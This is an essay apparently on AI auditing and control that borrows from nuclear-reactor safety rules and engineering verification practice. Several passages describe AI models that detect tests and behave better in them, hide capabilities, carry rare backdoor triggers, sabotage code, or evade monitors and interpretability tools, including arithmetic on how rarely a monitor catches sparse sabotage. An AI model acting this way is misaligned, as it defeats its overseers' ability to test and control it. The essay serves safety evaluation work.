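Appendix K fixed many of the choices that an analyst might otherwise make in the plant's favour. Decay heat is the simplest example. Let P₀ be the plant's licensed power and f(t) the fraction of it that radioactive decay still produces t seconds after shutdown, according to the standard of the time. The original Appendix K required a heat source of at least

Q(t) = 1.2 × 1.02 × P₀ × f(t) ≈ 1.22 P₀ f(t).

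The factor of 1.02 allowed for errors in measuring the plant's power, and the factor of 1.2 allowed for uncertainty in the decay-heat standard. Together, they required the analyst to assume about 22% more decay heat than the best estimate.

Other instructions required analysts to treat emergency water as lost if it arrived while steam was still rushing out of the break, the problem Semiscale had exposed. Once the calculation showed the cladding drying out in this early phase, analysts also could not assume that it would get wet again and return to efficient boiling before the phase ended.

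These rules only required knowing which direction was worse and being confident that the assumption was at least as bad as the truth, not knowing exactly how much water would bypass the core. For example, more decay heat or less water makes the cladding hotter.

### What the experiments changed

The NRC, the industry and several foreign institutions ran experiments over the following years. One facility, LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), was a small working reactor in Idaho built for loss-of-coolant tests. In its first large-break tests with nuclear fuel, in the late 1970s, the cladding became wet again within seconds and its temperature stayed far below the limit. Appendix K had forbidden analysts to count on this early rewetting.

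NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide to the later rule, describes Appendix K's methods as highly conservative. Engineers now expected much lower cladding temperatures than these methods produced, and they could estimate the difference from the experiments. The conservatism restricted how some plants could operate, and it took up the time of engineers at both the agency and the companies, who ran analyses "with assumptions known to be nonphysical."

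From 1983, the NRC accepted realistic methods for much of the calculation but kept the parts of Appendix K that were legal requirements. In September 1988, it amended the rule so that owners could choose a fully realistic calculation. Owners who did so had to compare the calculation with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. Appendix K remained an alternative, and NRC reviewers still look for either an estimate of uncertainty or demonstrable conservatism.

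IAEA's *Accident Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2002) lists three common combinations of models and inputs: pessimistic models with pessimistic inputs, realistic models with pessimistic inputs, and realistic models with realistic inputs, usually with an uncertainty analysis.

A realistic calculation requires care about errors in both directions, whereas a pessimistic one can tolerate errors on the safe side. In the 1989 guide, the NRC told analysts that a model should predict the average of the experimental data, not an upper bound. If they left out a phenomenon, they should normally add to the stated uncertainty instead of shifting the answer without saying so. They also did not have to combine conditions that could never occur together, such as the power peaks of fresh fuel and the decay heat of fuel near the end of its life.

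The rule also covers errors discovered after approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an owner must estimate how much each correction or change to the method alters the peak cladding temperature. A change of more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit counts as significant and requires a report within 30 days. The owner adds up successive changes by absolute size, so an increase of 30 degrees followed by a decrease of 30 counts as a change of 60. Counting them this way makes sense because two errors that cancel in one accident may not cancel in another.

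A developer could count changes to an AI audit the same way. Suppose that replacing the interpreter's language model raises its detection rate by four percentage points on a fixed set of models with planted objectives, and a new prompt then lowers the rate by four. The overall rate is unchanged, but the audit may now find different objectives. Counting the changes as a total of eight points would prompt someone to check whether it does.

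### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The five limits remain in force despite repeated attempts to revise them. The version of the rule current on 17 July 2026 lists no amendment since August 2007. The NRC's executive director for operations asked the commissioners to approve a replacement (McCree, 2016, *Draft Final Rule*), but they returned the draft to the staff in April 2024. In July 2025, the agency denied a petition to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and to cap the number of fuel rods that may burst.

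The NRC followed with a much larger proposal in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would add requirements for fuel that breaks up and escapes from burst rods. It would also let owners change some analysis methods without a separate review if the NRC had approved their programme for establishing a model's credibility. The NRC cites the FDA's 2023 guidance as the most prominent move toward this approach by another regulator. Public comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

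### From an accident scenario to an adequacy decision

The 1988 rule required a statement of uncertainty, but owners had no agreed way to produce one. The NRC sponsored a demonstration called CSAU (code scaling, applicability and uncertainty), published in 1989. It has 14 steps in three groups. Analysts begin by choosing one accident and one plant, ranking the physical phenomena, and checking whether the code can represent the important ones. They then freeze the code so nobody can adjust it later to improve the results. Next, they compare the frozen code with experiments and estimate its errors, including those that arise because the test rigs are smaller than the plant. Finally, they vary the uncertain quantities in the plant calculation and combine the effects into a range for the peak cladding temperature.

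The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006) announced Regulatory Guide 1.203, which extends this approach from pipe breaks to the other accidents a plant's design must withstand. Guide 1.203 sets out the evaluation model development and assessment process, which has four stages and a decision.

Developers first establish requirements. They specify the purpose of the analysis, the type of plant and accident, and the figures of merit, which are the calculated quantities that the decision will be based on. For a pipe break, these include peak cladding temperature. Developers then identify and rank the phenomena that affect those quantities.

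Next, they build an assessment base, the set of experiments they will judge the model against. Separate-effects tests isolate one phenomenon, such as steam condensing on cold water. Integral tests, such as those at LOFT, reproduce a whole accident at reduced size. If an important phenomenon has no adequate data, somebody has to run a new test.

The developers plan and assemble the evaluation model only after that. The model's legal definition also includes the parts of the analysis done outside the computer.

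In the fourth stage, developers check each equation against data for the phenomenon it describes (the bottom-up check) and check whether the assembled model reproduces integral tests (the top-down check). A code can get the right temperature in an integral test because it overestimates both the heat and the cooling, and the bottom-up check may expose this. The process ends with a decision on whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the developers return to whichever stage caused the problem.

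Most of this could carry over to an audit of the coding assistant from the earlier example. Models with planted objectives would serve as integral tests, which check whether the whole audit finds the objective. Separate-effects tests would check one tool at a time, for instance by testing whether its natural-language description of an activation is true. Developers would freeze the interpreter's language model, prompts and tools before the assessment. Using both top-down and bottom-up checks is especially useful here, because an interpreter can give the right answer without using the evidence. Haklay and colleagues' agent, which seemed to have memorised at least one published answer, could have passed a top-down check and failed a bottom-up one.

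The figure of merit is harder to transfer. Peak cladding temperature is a property of the reactor that instruments can measure in a test. "No concealed objective" has no such scale. A developer could use the rate at which the assistant sabotages code, but in the most concerning case that rate is zero in every test and rises later. The audit's miss rate on planted models is measurable, but it describes the audit rather than the assistant.

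### Ranking what could go wrong

A phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT, records the ranking of phenomena. A panel of specialists divides an accident into phases, lists the processes that might matter in each part of the plant and ranks them by their effect on the figure of merit. The original CSAU demonstration considered a large pipe break in a pressurised water reactor. Its phases were blowdown, when water and steam rush out; refill, when emergency water fills the bottom of the vessel; and reflood, when that water rises through the core.

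| Phenomenon | Phase with a high rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heat stored in the fuel before the break | Blowdown | It reaches the cladding as cooling collapses |
| Steam condensing on emergency water | Refill | It affects how much water gets past the escaping steam |
| Decay heat | Reflood | It keeps heating the rods while water climbs slowly |

Decay heat is the reason the plant needs emergency cooling, but it ranked low during blowdown because heat already in the fuel matters more in those first seconds.

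Later panels added a second grade for how well each phenomenon was understood. A regulator can use the two grades together to decide where to spend money. A highly important but poorly understood phenomenon needs an experiment. An equally important one that is well understood needs only a check that the code handles it, and an unimportant one can stay uncertain.

The grades depend on the quality of the panel's judgement. Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, criticise both CSAU and the later process for leaving expert judgement largely implicit, including judgements about the ranking and about which data apply. Biases can then go unnoticed in complicated scenarios. They propose recording the judgements as probabilities in a formal network, where others can inspect and revise them.

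### A draft table for AI models

For the coding assistant, the equivalent question is which mechanisms could make the model sabotage users' code even though it has passed its tests. The rows below are invented for illustration, and no panel has agreed on the grades.

| Mechanism | Importance | State of knowledge | Test that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model detects tests and behaves better in them | High | Partial | Repeat the tests while suppressing its internal representation of being tested |
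| A rare trigger switches on harmful behaviour | High | Partial | Have auditors search models without knowing which contain a trigger |
| The model exploits faults in the program that scored its training | Medium | Partial | Plant the habit in several models by different training methods |
| A harmful aim emerges only during long unattended work | High | Poor | Compare activations early and late in tasks that last for days |
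| The model plans in a form that current tools don't represent | High | Very poor | Train a planted-objective model to evade the tools, then audit it |

Knowledge of triggers is only partial because the researchers who built the classifier that detected the 2024 backdoor so well knew what they had planted. The third row gets a medium grade because many exploits are harmless, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The grade would be higher if the assistant had learned to write code that passes automatic checks but doesn't work.

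Even this short draft could change how a developer spends its money. The last two rows would get funding first, because they have high importance and the weakest knowledge. Another run on a familiar planted-objective model would mostly add knowledge about the third row, which is the least urgent. The grades also depend on the use, so the fourth row might drop to low importance for an assistant whose sessions last ten minutes.

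The mechanisms in different rows also interact. A model that can detect tests could use the absence of a test as its trigger, which would make test detection and the trigger a single mechanism. Reactor phenomena interact too, which is why the assessment base includes integral tests, but their interactions follow the same physics as the individual phenomena.

### Whether the list can be complete

No one can show that the five rows are a complete list. A reactor panel starts with conservation of mass, momentum and energy, the known properties of water and metal, and decades of experiments. It may misjudge how quickly steam condenses, but it knows that the water cannot disappear. An AI panel has no comparable account of the ways a trained network could come to behave badly.

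A defender of the transfer can reply that the reactor lists were also incomplete and that tests corrected them. Semiscale tests drew attention to the loss of emergency cooling water, and LOFT tests to early rewetting. As late as 1996, Taylor warned the NRC's commissioners in *Thermal-Hydraulic Five-Year Research Plan* that new data from foreign test rigs could change the agency's understanding of accident scenarios. He also reported that developers had built the existing codes for large breaks, and that operating experience and newer reactor designs had shown the need to cover a wider range of conditions.

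One remaining gap concerns fuel fragments, which can escape into the core when hot cladding balloons and bursts under internal pressure. Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC about this, arguing that current analyses assume no fuel escapes, although in reality some would. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), the NRC agreed with him on this point but denied the petition. It rejected his proposed limits for lack of evidence, and it judged existing plants safe because its studies predicted that a large break would disperse only 1% to 3% of the core's fuel, even with conservative thresholds for dispersal. It accepted that dispersal could threaten cooling at higher burnup, when the fuel has produced more energy.

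This case supports the defender, since regulators have relied for decades on analyses that omit an expected phenomenon. It also shows that correction can be slow, as the fuel maker Framatome told the NRC that the general aspects of the phenomenon had been known since the 1980s. More importantly, the agency could tolerate the omission because it had a separate estimate of how large the effect would be. The amount of fuel in a core is fixed, and engineers can estimate how much would come out. Nobody can yet put a similar bound on what an unlisted mechanism might do in a language model.

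Auditors have a partial substitute for the engineers' mass balance. They can measure how much of an activation a sparse autoencoder's features fail to reproduce. But even a small remainder may contain the part that matters. If a kilogram of water is missing from a test rig, its effect on cooling is limited by the heat it can absorb. A tiny component of an activation has no such limit, because later layers can amplify it.

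The defender's reply is weakest on the integral tests. These tests can reveal a phenomenon that nobody listed, because water escapes from a broken pipe whether or not anyone predicted it. A behavioural test of an AI model can do the same only if the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. The first row of the draft table describes a mechanism that can make this condition fail, and so can prevent testers from discovering mechanisms that aren't listed.

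Reactor designs also change slowly, which gives tests time to correct the lists. Even so, experience with one reactor type may not transfer to another. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC independently, commented on the July 2026 proposal in a letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It pointed out that some existing requirements reflect the operating history and weaknesses of water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for new types. AI developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors.

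Researchers can still use an incomplete table to guide their work and record what nobody has tested. The table can support a claim that auditors looked for each of the five mechanisms, with an estimate of how well they could have detected each one, but it can't show that every possible mechanism is absent, even if the panel adds more rows.

### Whether AI has an Appendix K

The regulators of 1974 also lacked a complete account of the accident, and they dealt with this by assuming the worst. The closest equivalent for AI is to treat a model as misaligned by default. The developer assumes the model will try to cause harm and deploys it in a way that limits how much it could do. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed this idea in 2023 under the name AI control. Its researchers had GPT-4 try to slip backdoors into programs, then measured how well a weaker, trusted model and a small amount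 of human checking could stop it.

Like Appendix K, the approach uses a pessimistic assumption in place of knowledge. A developer who assumes the model has bad intentions doesn't need to know its real ones, so the safety argument no longer depends on an audit that found no concealed objective. If the controls work, the audit has less influence and the evidence supporting it can be weaker.

Besides the model's intentions, the developer must make an assumption about its ability to evade the controls. If the developer assumes unlimited ability, no control is adequate and the model can't be used, whereas plants could still run under Appendix K. If the developer assumes the ability its own testers elicited, how pessimistic the assumption is depends on how good the testers were. Appendix K's 1.2 multiplier was based on a physical measurement of decay heat, but a model might hide its ability during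 testing.

It can also be hard to tell which assumption is worse. Suppose a monitor catches each act of sabotage with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A model that sabotages 50 tasks escapes detection with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, while one that sabotages a single task escapes with probability 90%. Constant hostility is easier to catch, even though it sounds like the worst case, and a single well-chosen act might do most of the damage. The nuclear rule's requirement to calculate a range of breaks until the worst is clear is a better guide here than Appendix K's fixed factors. A developer could likewise test its controls against a range of attack rates.

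Pessimism could also apply to the audit itself. If an audit detects a fraction d of concealed objectives and raises a false alarm on a fraction a of innocent models, a clean result multiplies the odds of a concealed objective by

L = (1 − d) / (1 − a).

With invented values of d = 0.9 and a = 0.1, L is 0.11 and a clean result divides the odds by nine. A cautious reviewer might assume that real objectives are harder to find than planted ones and reduce d to 0.5. L then rises to 0.56, and the odds fall by less than half. Lowering d is sensible, but the choice of 0.5 is arbitrary because no body of experiments shows whether it is pessimistic enough. If real objectives always evade the audit, L is about 1 or higher and the clean result gives no reassurance.

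Pessimistic rules for deployment therefore look more useful than pessimistic discounts on findings, since a developer can test a monitor against deliberate attacks but can't yet test an audit against objectives that arose on their own. Such rules would also come under pressure, because developers would dislike having to keep their models under constant supervision, just as owners disliked Appendix K for restricting their plants. The NRC relaxed its requirement after 14 years of experiments, many on rigs built for the purpose, and still required each owner to show that the new calculation applied to its own plant. A developer that lifted its controls because an interpreter had succeeded on one planted-objective model would have far less evidence for doing so.

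## Checking that the tool computes what it should

A calculation can match an experiment by luck even when its code contains a mistake, so verification comes before validation. Pathmanathan divides verification into two questions. The first, which engineers call code verification, is whether the programmers implemented the mathematical model correctly. The second, which they call calculation verification, is how large the numerical error is.

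### A problem built from its answer

Code verification starts with ordinary software quality practices. Developers keep old versions, log known bugs and rerun a fixed set of tests after every change. Rerunning the tests catches changes that break working code, but not a formula that was wrong from the start. To find that kind of error, developers need a problem with a known answer, and few realistic problems have one.

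The method of manufactured solutions gets round this by starting from the answer. The developer picks a solution, substitutes it into the governing equation and works out what problem it solves. Take a rod of length 1, with both ends at temperature zero and a heater along its length. In suitable units, the steady temperature T obeys

−T″(x) = q(x),

where q(x) is the heat supplied at point x. If the developer chooses T(x) = sin(πx), the equation requires q(x) = π² sin(πx). The code receives this q and should return a temperature of exactly 1 at the middle of the rod.

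The tool's answer will be slightly off because the tool replaces the smooth rod with a row of evenly spaced points. In theory, the standard method's error is proportional to the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing should quarter the error.

| Cells along the rod | Calculated temperature at the middle | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0530 | 0.0530 |
| 8 | 1.0130 | 0.0130 |
| 16 | 1.0032 | 0.0032 |

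The code passes. If the error had only halved each time, the developer would suspect a bug or, as Jakeman and colleagues note, a grid still too coarse for the theory to apply.

Calculation verification applies the same idea to the real problem, where nobody knows the answer. Suppose an engineer has only the middle column. The result changed by 0.0400 at the first refinement and by 0.0098 at the second, about a quarter as much, so the error is shrinking as theory predicts. If the finest grid has error e, the one before it has error 4e, and the difference between them is 3e. The remaining error is therefore about 0.0098 / 3, or 0.0033, and subtracting it from 1.0032 gives 0.9999. This method, called Richardson extrapolation, estimates the error without using the true value.

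Refining the grid doesn't remove every error. Many codes solve their equations by repeatedly correcting an estimate, and stopping too early leaves a solver error. The user can also enter a wrong input, put a coarse grid where the stress changes fastest, or misread the output.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A sank in a fjord near Stavanger. *Sleipner A GBS*, Lindberg's account from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes a loud bang at 05.49, when the crew had almost submerged the base for its final pressure tests. The base had 24 cells, each 12 metres across. The failure began at a tricell, a triangular concrete frame where cells meet.

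The designers had calculated the stresses by the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces, much as the rod was divided into cells. An excerpt from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, attributes the failure to an inaccurate finite element approximation of the tricell. The calculation underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, which would make the real stresses almost 1.9 times what the designers had allowed for. The accident cost about $700 million.

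The designers used that number to design the reinforcement. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel links that tie concrete together through its thickness, because of what the analysis had predicted. Stirrups higher up the wall, or certain steel bars about half a metre longer, would have let the tricell resist about 20 more metres of water. Ivar (1997), a SINTEF paper, attributes the failure to simultaneous errors in the analysis and the detailing of the steel. According to Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder's own inquiry also found the analysis at fault, and full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed the causes.

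The designers used NASTRAN, a popular commercial program, so more code verification would probably not have saved the platform, but checking this particular calculation might have. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06 (April 2016)* (2016) uses the accident as an exercise for engineers. Finite element stresses need not balance the applied load exactly, and a finer grid reduces the imbalance. NAFEMS also suggests a hand calculation. For a simple wall of span L under uniform water pressure p, each end must carry a shear force of pL/2 per metre of height, whatever grid the computer uses. Comparing such a figure with the program's output would have given an engineer a reason to stop.

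### Networks with known contents

In interpretability, the closest equivalent to a manufactured solution is a network whose algorithm researchers know because they built it. They can set the weights by hand or compile them from a short program, then check whether the tool recovers the algorithm. This is a stricter test than planting one property in an ordinary model, because the rest of that model remains unknown.

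Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, built a simpler version that has known features but no algorithm. They made up 100 features, each a direction in a 32-dimensional space. The first 80 pointed in generic directions, and the last 20 lay in one plane. They added eight features at a time to produce activations, then trained sparse autoencoders on them from different random seeds. The autoencoders recovered the first 80 features almost perfectly. A feature found in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly.

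The autoencoders each found roughly the right plane but learned different directions within it, because any direction in a plane is a mixture of two others and so there are many ways to describe the same activations. This result is useful for verification because it identifies a kind of problem on which the tool goes wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the same mechanism explains every irreproducible feature in a real language model.

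Engineers also test codes on problems where nothing should happen. With no heat supplied, the rod should stay at zero. The equivalent for an interpretability tool is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on randomised versions, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain them. They scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to recognise words on which the feature was active.

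The scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. A further control that gave every word fresh random numbers each time it occurred scored near chance. A high score on a large model is therefore poor evidence that the feature reflects anything the model learned.

The tool may still have described something real, since Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network passes on some of the structure of its input text, which an autoencoder could pick up. Another measure did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words only in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Reproducibility also distinguished the two. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a randomised copy, the share of reproducible features collapsed,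 even though explanation scores could remain high.

### Refining a dictionary instead of a grid

An interpretability tool has settings that should not change the conclusion. The random seed is the clearest example, because researchers choose it arbitrarily. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order with different seeds. It counts two matched features as shared if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a single run misses features that a researcher would have found meaningful.

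Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, took one as the reference, and gave each of its features a reappearance rate,

p̂ = (number of other autoencoders with a match) / 95.

The mean was about 0.75, higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, though the matching rule was looser and the dictionary smaller. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs. About 8% to 10% of features, which the researchers call unstable, reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

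If a larger dictionary worked like a finer grid, the unstable share would shrink steadily as the dictionary grew. Three of their settings give three different patterns:

| Share of unstable features | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |

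An engineer would reject a calculation if its grid study gave a result like the one in the last row. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell and then levelled off near 8%.

The unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed them, the autoencoder's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions barely got worse, even though they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Many unstable features responded to fragments of spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". But the removal results are averages over ordinary text, and unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. An auditor looking for a rare trigger can't dismiss a feature because it seldom matters.

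Seeds affect which features exist. The next choices affect how good their explanations look. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four of them: the collection of text, the random sample of passages drawn from it, the language model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. They scored about 250 features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured consistency with the intraclass correlation,

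ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within a feature)].

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is near 1 if each feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and near 0 if the variation within a feature is much larger than the differences between features. For the simulation score, which compares predicted with real activations, rewording the explanation left the ICC at 0.86 and 0.93 in the two models. Changing the language model that wrote the explanation lowered the ICC to 0.57 and 0.44. Drawing a new sample of passages from the same collection lowered it to about zero in both models.

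The average score over all features stayed fairly steady across samples, but the ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another only about as much as chance would produce. A reader who saw only the average would miss this. An AI interpreter that starts with the most interpretable features would start with a different set after every draw. The ICC can also be low because the features really are similar in quality, but then there is no special reason to focus on the top ten.

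### Use error by an AI interpreter

Running the same code twice with the same inputs normally gives the same answer, but an AI interpreter may choose different inputs the second time. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, recorded 1,140 runs of general-purpose agents built on six language models, each repeating the same 19 tasks. Similarity between repeats averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools, but only 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. None of the tasks involved interpretability. For an interpreter, the arguments would include the prompt and the component to test, so most of the experimental design lies in the arguments, which varied more than the choice and order of tools.

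Haklay and colleagues measured interpretability agents and reported substantial variation from run to run. Their agent grouped circuit components that supposedly do the same job. To check the groups without relying on human answers, the researchers swapped weights between pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between words. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers turned the results into a score from −1 to 1, which is higher when heads resemble others in their own group more than those outside it.

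On an acronym-completion task, the agent's groupings scored −0.02 on average, with a spread of ±0.17, and the best run scored 0.30. Groups published by human experts scored 0.16, and random groups scored −0.18. A developer who reported only the best run could claim to have beaten the experts, even though the average run scored well below them. In engineering terms, this would be a use error in the reporting, and the remedy is to set the number of runs beforehand and publish them all.

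Another test checked whether the agent used its tools at all. Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published account of one circuit, so Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result it received for that circuit with a scrambled copy of itself. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled part exceeded 70%, so the agent wasn't simply reciting what it had memorised. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could identify the circuit despite the noise or because it filled the gaps from memory. This experiment can't distinguish between the two. Any developer could run the same test on an audit, and an interpreter fails verification if it submits the same confident report when its tools return nonsense.

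Newer models don't seem to have removed the variation. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild hidden electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins. This is only analogous to reading a neural network, but a test can settle whether the answer is right. With guidance about the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed 7 of 18 tasks in both of two runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6. Their scores on the same task differed between runs by an average of 11.0 and 7.1 percentage points, respectively. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had smaller gaps, but only because they scored near zero both times.

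### Why agreement between runs isn't an error estimate

Those last two models are repeatable and wrong, and the Sleipner calculation probably was too. If the designers had rerun it on the same grid, they would have got the same stress, 47% too low. Refining the grid could have exposed the error, because a finer grid moves the answer toward the exact solution of the equations at a rate that theory predicts. Comparing two runs of an autoencoder with different seeds shows how much they differ from each other, but not how far either is from the truth.

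Jakeman and colleagues explain why machine learning lacks the theory behind convergence tests. Neural networks have no known convergence rates outside special cases, nobody has a general procedure for enlarging them as data grows, and training may not find the best solution. The authors recommend running the tests anyway, repeating the training with different seeds and data samples, and reporting how much the results vary. They are writing about networks that imitate physical simulations, where the right answer is a number, which it may not be in interpretability.

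For explanations, it isn't clear what should converge. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. If they are right, refinement will not lead to a single correct dictionary. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the individual unstable features changed with the seed, together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. A future convergence theory might therefore apply to regions, although an auditor would still have to say what a region means.

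Until then, developers can make a tool more repeatable without making it more accurate. Of the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, the oldest had only 0.3% unstable features, but it reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, against 89% for a less stable design of similar sparsity. Tools can also agree because they share settings. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think other researchers' success in matching features between neighbouring layers of that collection probably depended on the shared seed.

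Repeated runs are still worth doing, though they help more when the runs disagree than when none of them finds anything. Suppose a developer audits the coding assistant ten times, with five autoencoders and two interpreters. If one run reports a concealed objective and nine don't, the developer can test that specific claim by experiment and find out whether the one or the nine were mistaken. If no run reports a concealed objective, all ten may share a flaw, such as autoencoders that can't represent the objective, and an eleventh run of the same kind won't reveal it.

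## Comparing the tool's results with known answers

Ten audits that find nothing may all have the same flaw. A developer can check for one by running the same audit on a model whose concealed objective someone already knows. This is a form of validation. V&V 40 uses the term "comparator" for the test or data against which results are compared. It grades the comparator's quality as well as the agreement, because close agreement with a poor test is weak evidence.

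### What makes a comparison strong

*Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the standard's validation factors. They cover the model's form and inputs, the comparator's samples and test conditions, whether the model and comparator had equivalent inputs, and how rigorously the engineers compared the outputs.

The data must also be independent of the choices that went into the model. In *Verification and validation for marine applications of CFD*, Eça and Hoekstra (2013) simulated a tanker hull, keeping the physics the same and changing only the grid and the scheme for approximating the equations. The pressure resistance coefficient, one component of the drag, ranged from 0.0007 to 0.00171. An engineer who already knows the measured value can therefore probably find settings that reproduce it, perhaps without meaning to. It is safer to record the prediction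 before anyone sees the measurement.

The tanker also illustrates mismatched inputs. The simulation assumed no surface waves. The towing-tank experiment included waves, and its report gave no uncertainties. A wind-tunnel experiment had no waves, but the tunnel walls affected the flow and nobody had corrected for that effect. In each case, the difference between simulation and experiment included both the model's error and the effect of slightly different conditions.

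A US Navy research programme in the late 1990s took more care to separate sources of error. Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* describes experiments on ship models in three towing tanks and calculations with two codes. Both the developers and other groups ran the codes. This arrangement lets researchers tell whether a good result depends on one tank or on the people who wrote the software.

The number of samples matters because one object may be unusual. In *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, engineers validated a heart-pump simulation against a single silicone ventricle, using data that others had collected for a different purpose. They rated their number of samples A, the lowest grade on their scale. That grade met their goal because they only wanted to reproduce that bench experiment, but a single ventricle would be weak evidence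 about a range of patients.

Engineers also have to choose which outputs to compare. Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, based their choice on the decision at stake, which was whether an automated ventilator could safely reduce its support for a patient. A close match on some other lung measurement would not have helped with that decision, so they chose the volume of each breath, the breathing rate, the carbon dioxide at the end of a breath, and the ways the patient and ventilator can fall out of sync.

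ASME's draft slides describe four levels of rigour for comparing two results. The lowest is to look at them side by side. The second is to calculate the difference, the third is to include the uncertainty in one result, and the fourth is to include it in both. *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* adds that some uses may call for a statistical test against random predictions. Such a test is especially relevant to interpretability, where a vague description can match many things by chance.

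The last requirement is that the team decide beforehand how closely the tool's results must match the known answers. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* argues that the allowable difference should depend on the model risk. In its example, a simulation predicts whether shear stress in a nozzle is low enough to avoid damaging red blood cells. A 20% error may not change the conclusion if the calculated stress is far below the damaging level, but it could reverse the conclusion if the stress is close to that level.

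### Comparison error and validation uncertainty

ASME's V&V 20 standard, now called VVUQ 20, gives a way to calculate how far a model is from the truth. Let S be the simulated value, D the experimental value and

E = S − D

the comparison error. S contains errors from the model's assumptions, its inputs and its numerical solution. D contains a measurement error. Writing δ for each error and subtracting gives

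E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D.

Only the first term concerns whether the model describes the world correctly. Engineers don't know the other three errors, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the errors are independent, these estimates combine into the validation uncertainty,

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

and δ_model should lie in the interval E ± u_val. In an example with normally distributed errors, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) uses E ± 2u_val for 95% probability.

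Eça and Hoekstra report results from a workshop where participants calculated the flow over a backward-facing step. The flow separates at the edge of the step and touches the floor again further downstream, 6.26 step heights away in the experiment. The participants used different approximations for turbulence, and the table shows four of their results. U_val here is already the 95% value, so it doesn't need to be doubled.

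| Turbulence model and code | S | E | U_val | Range for the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spalart–Allmaras, FLUENT | 5.77 | −0.49 | 0.19 | −0.68 to −0.30 |
| Standard k–ε, FLUENT | 5.55 | −0.71 | 1.36 | −2.07 to +0.65 |
| Standard k–ε, CADYF | 5.47 | −0.79 | 0.10 | −0.89 to −0.69 |
| SST, PARNASSOS | 6.21 | −0.05 | 0.61 | −0.66 to +0.56 |

In the first row, the whole range is below zero, so the turbulence model almost certainly puts the point too close to the step. In the second row, E is larger, but the result might appear to pass because the calculation is so imprecise that the range includes zero. The third row uses the same turbulence model with a much smaller numerical uncertainty, which makes the error clear. The fourth result agrees best with the experiment, but its error could still be more than half a step height.

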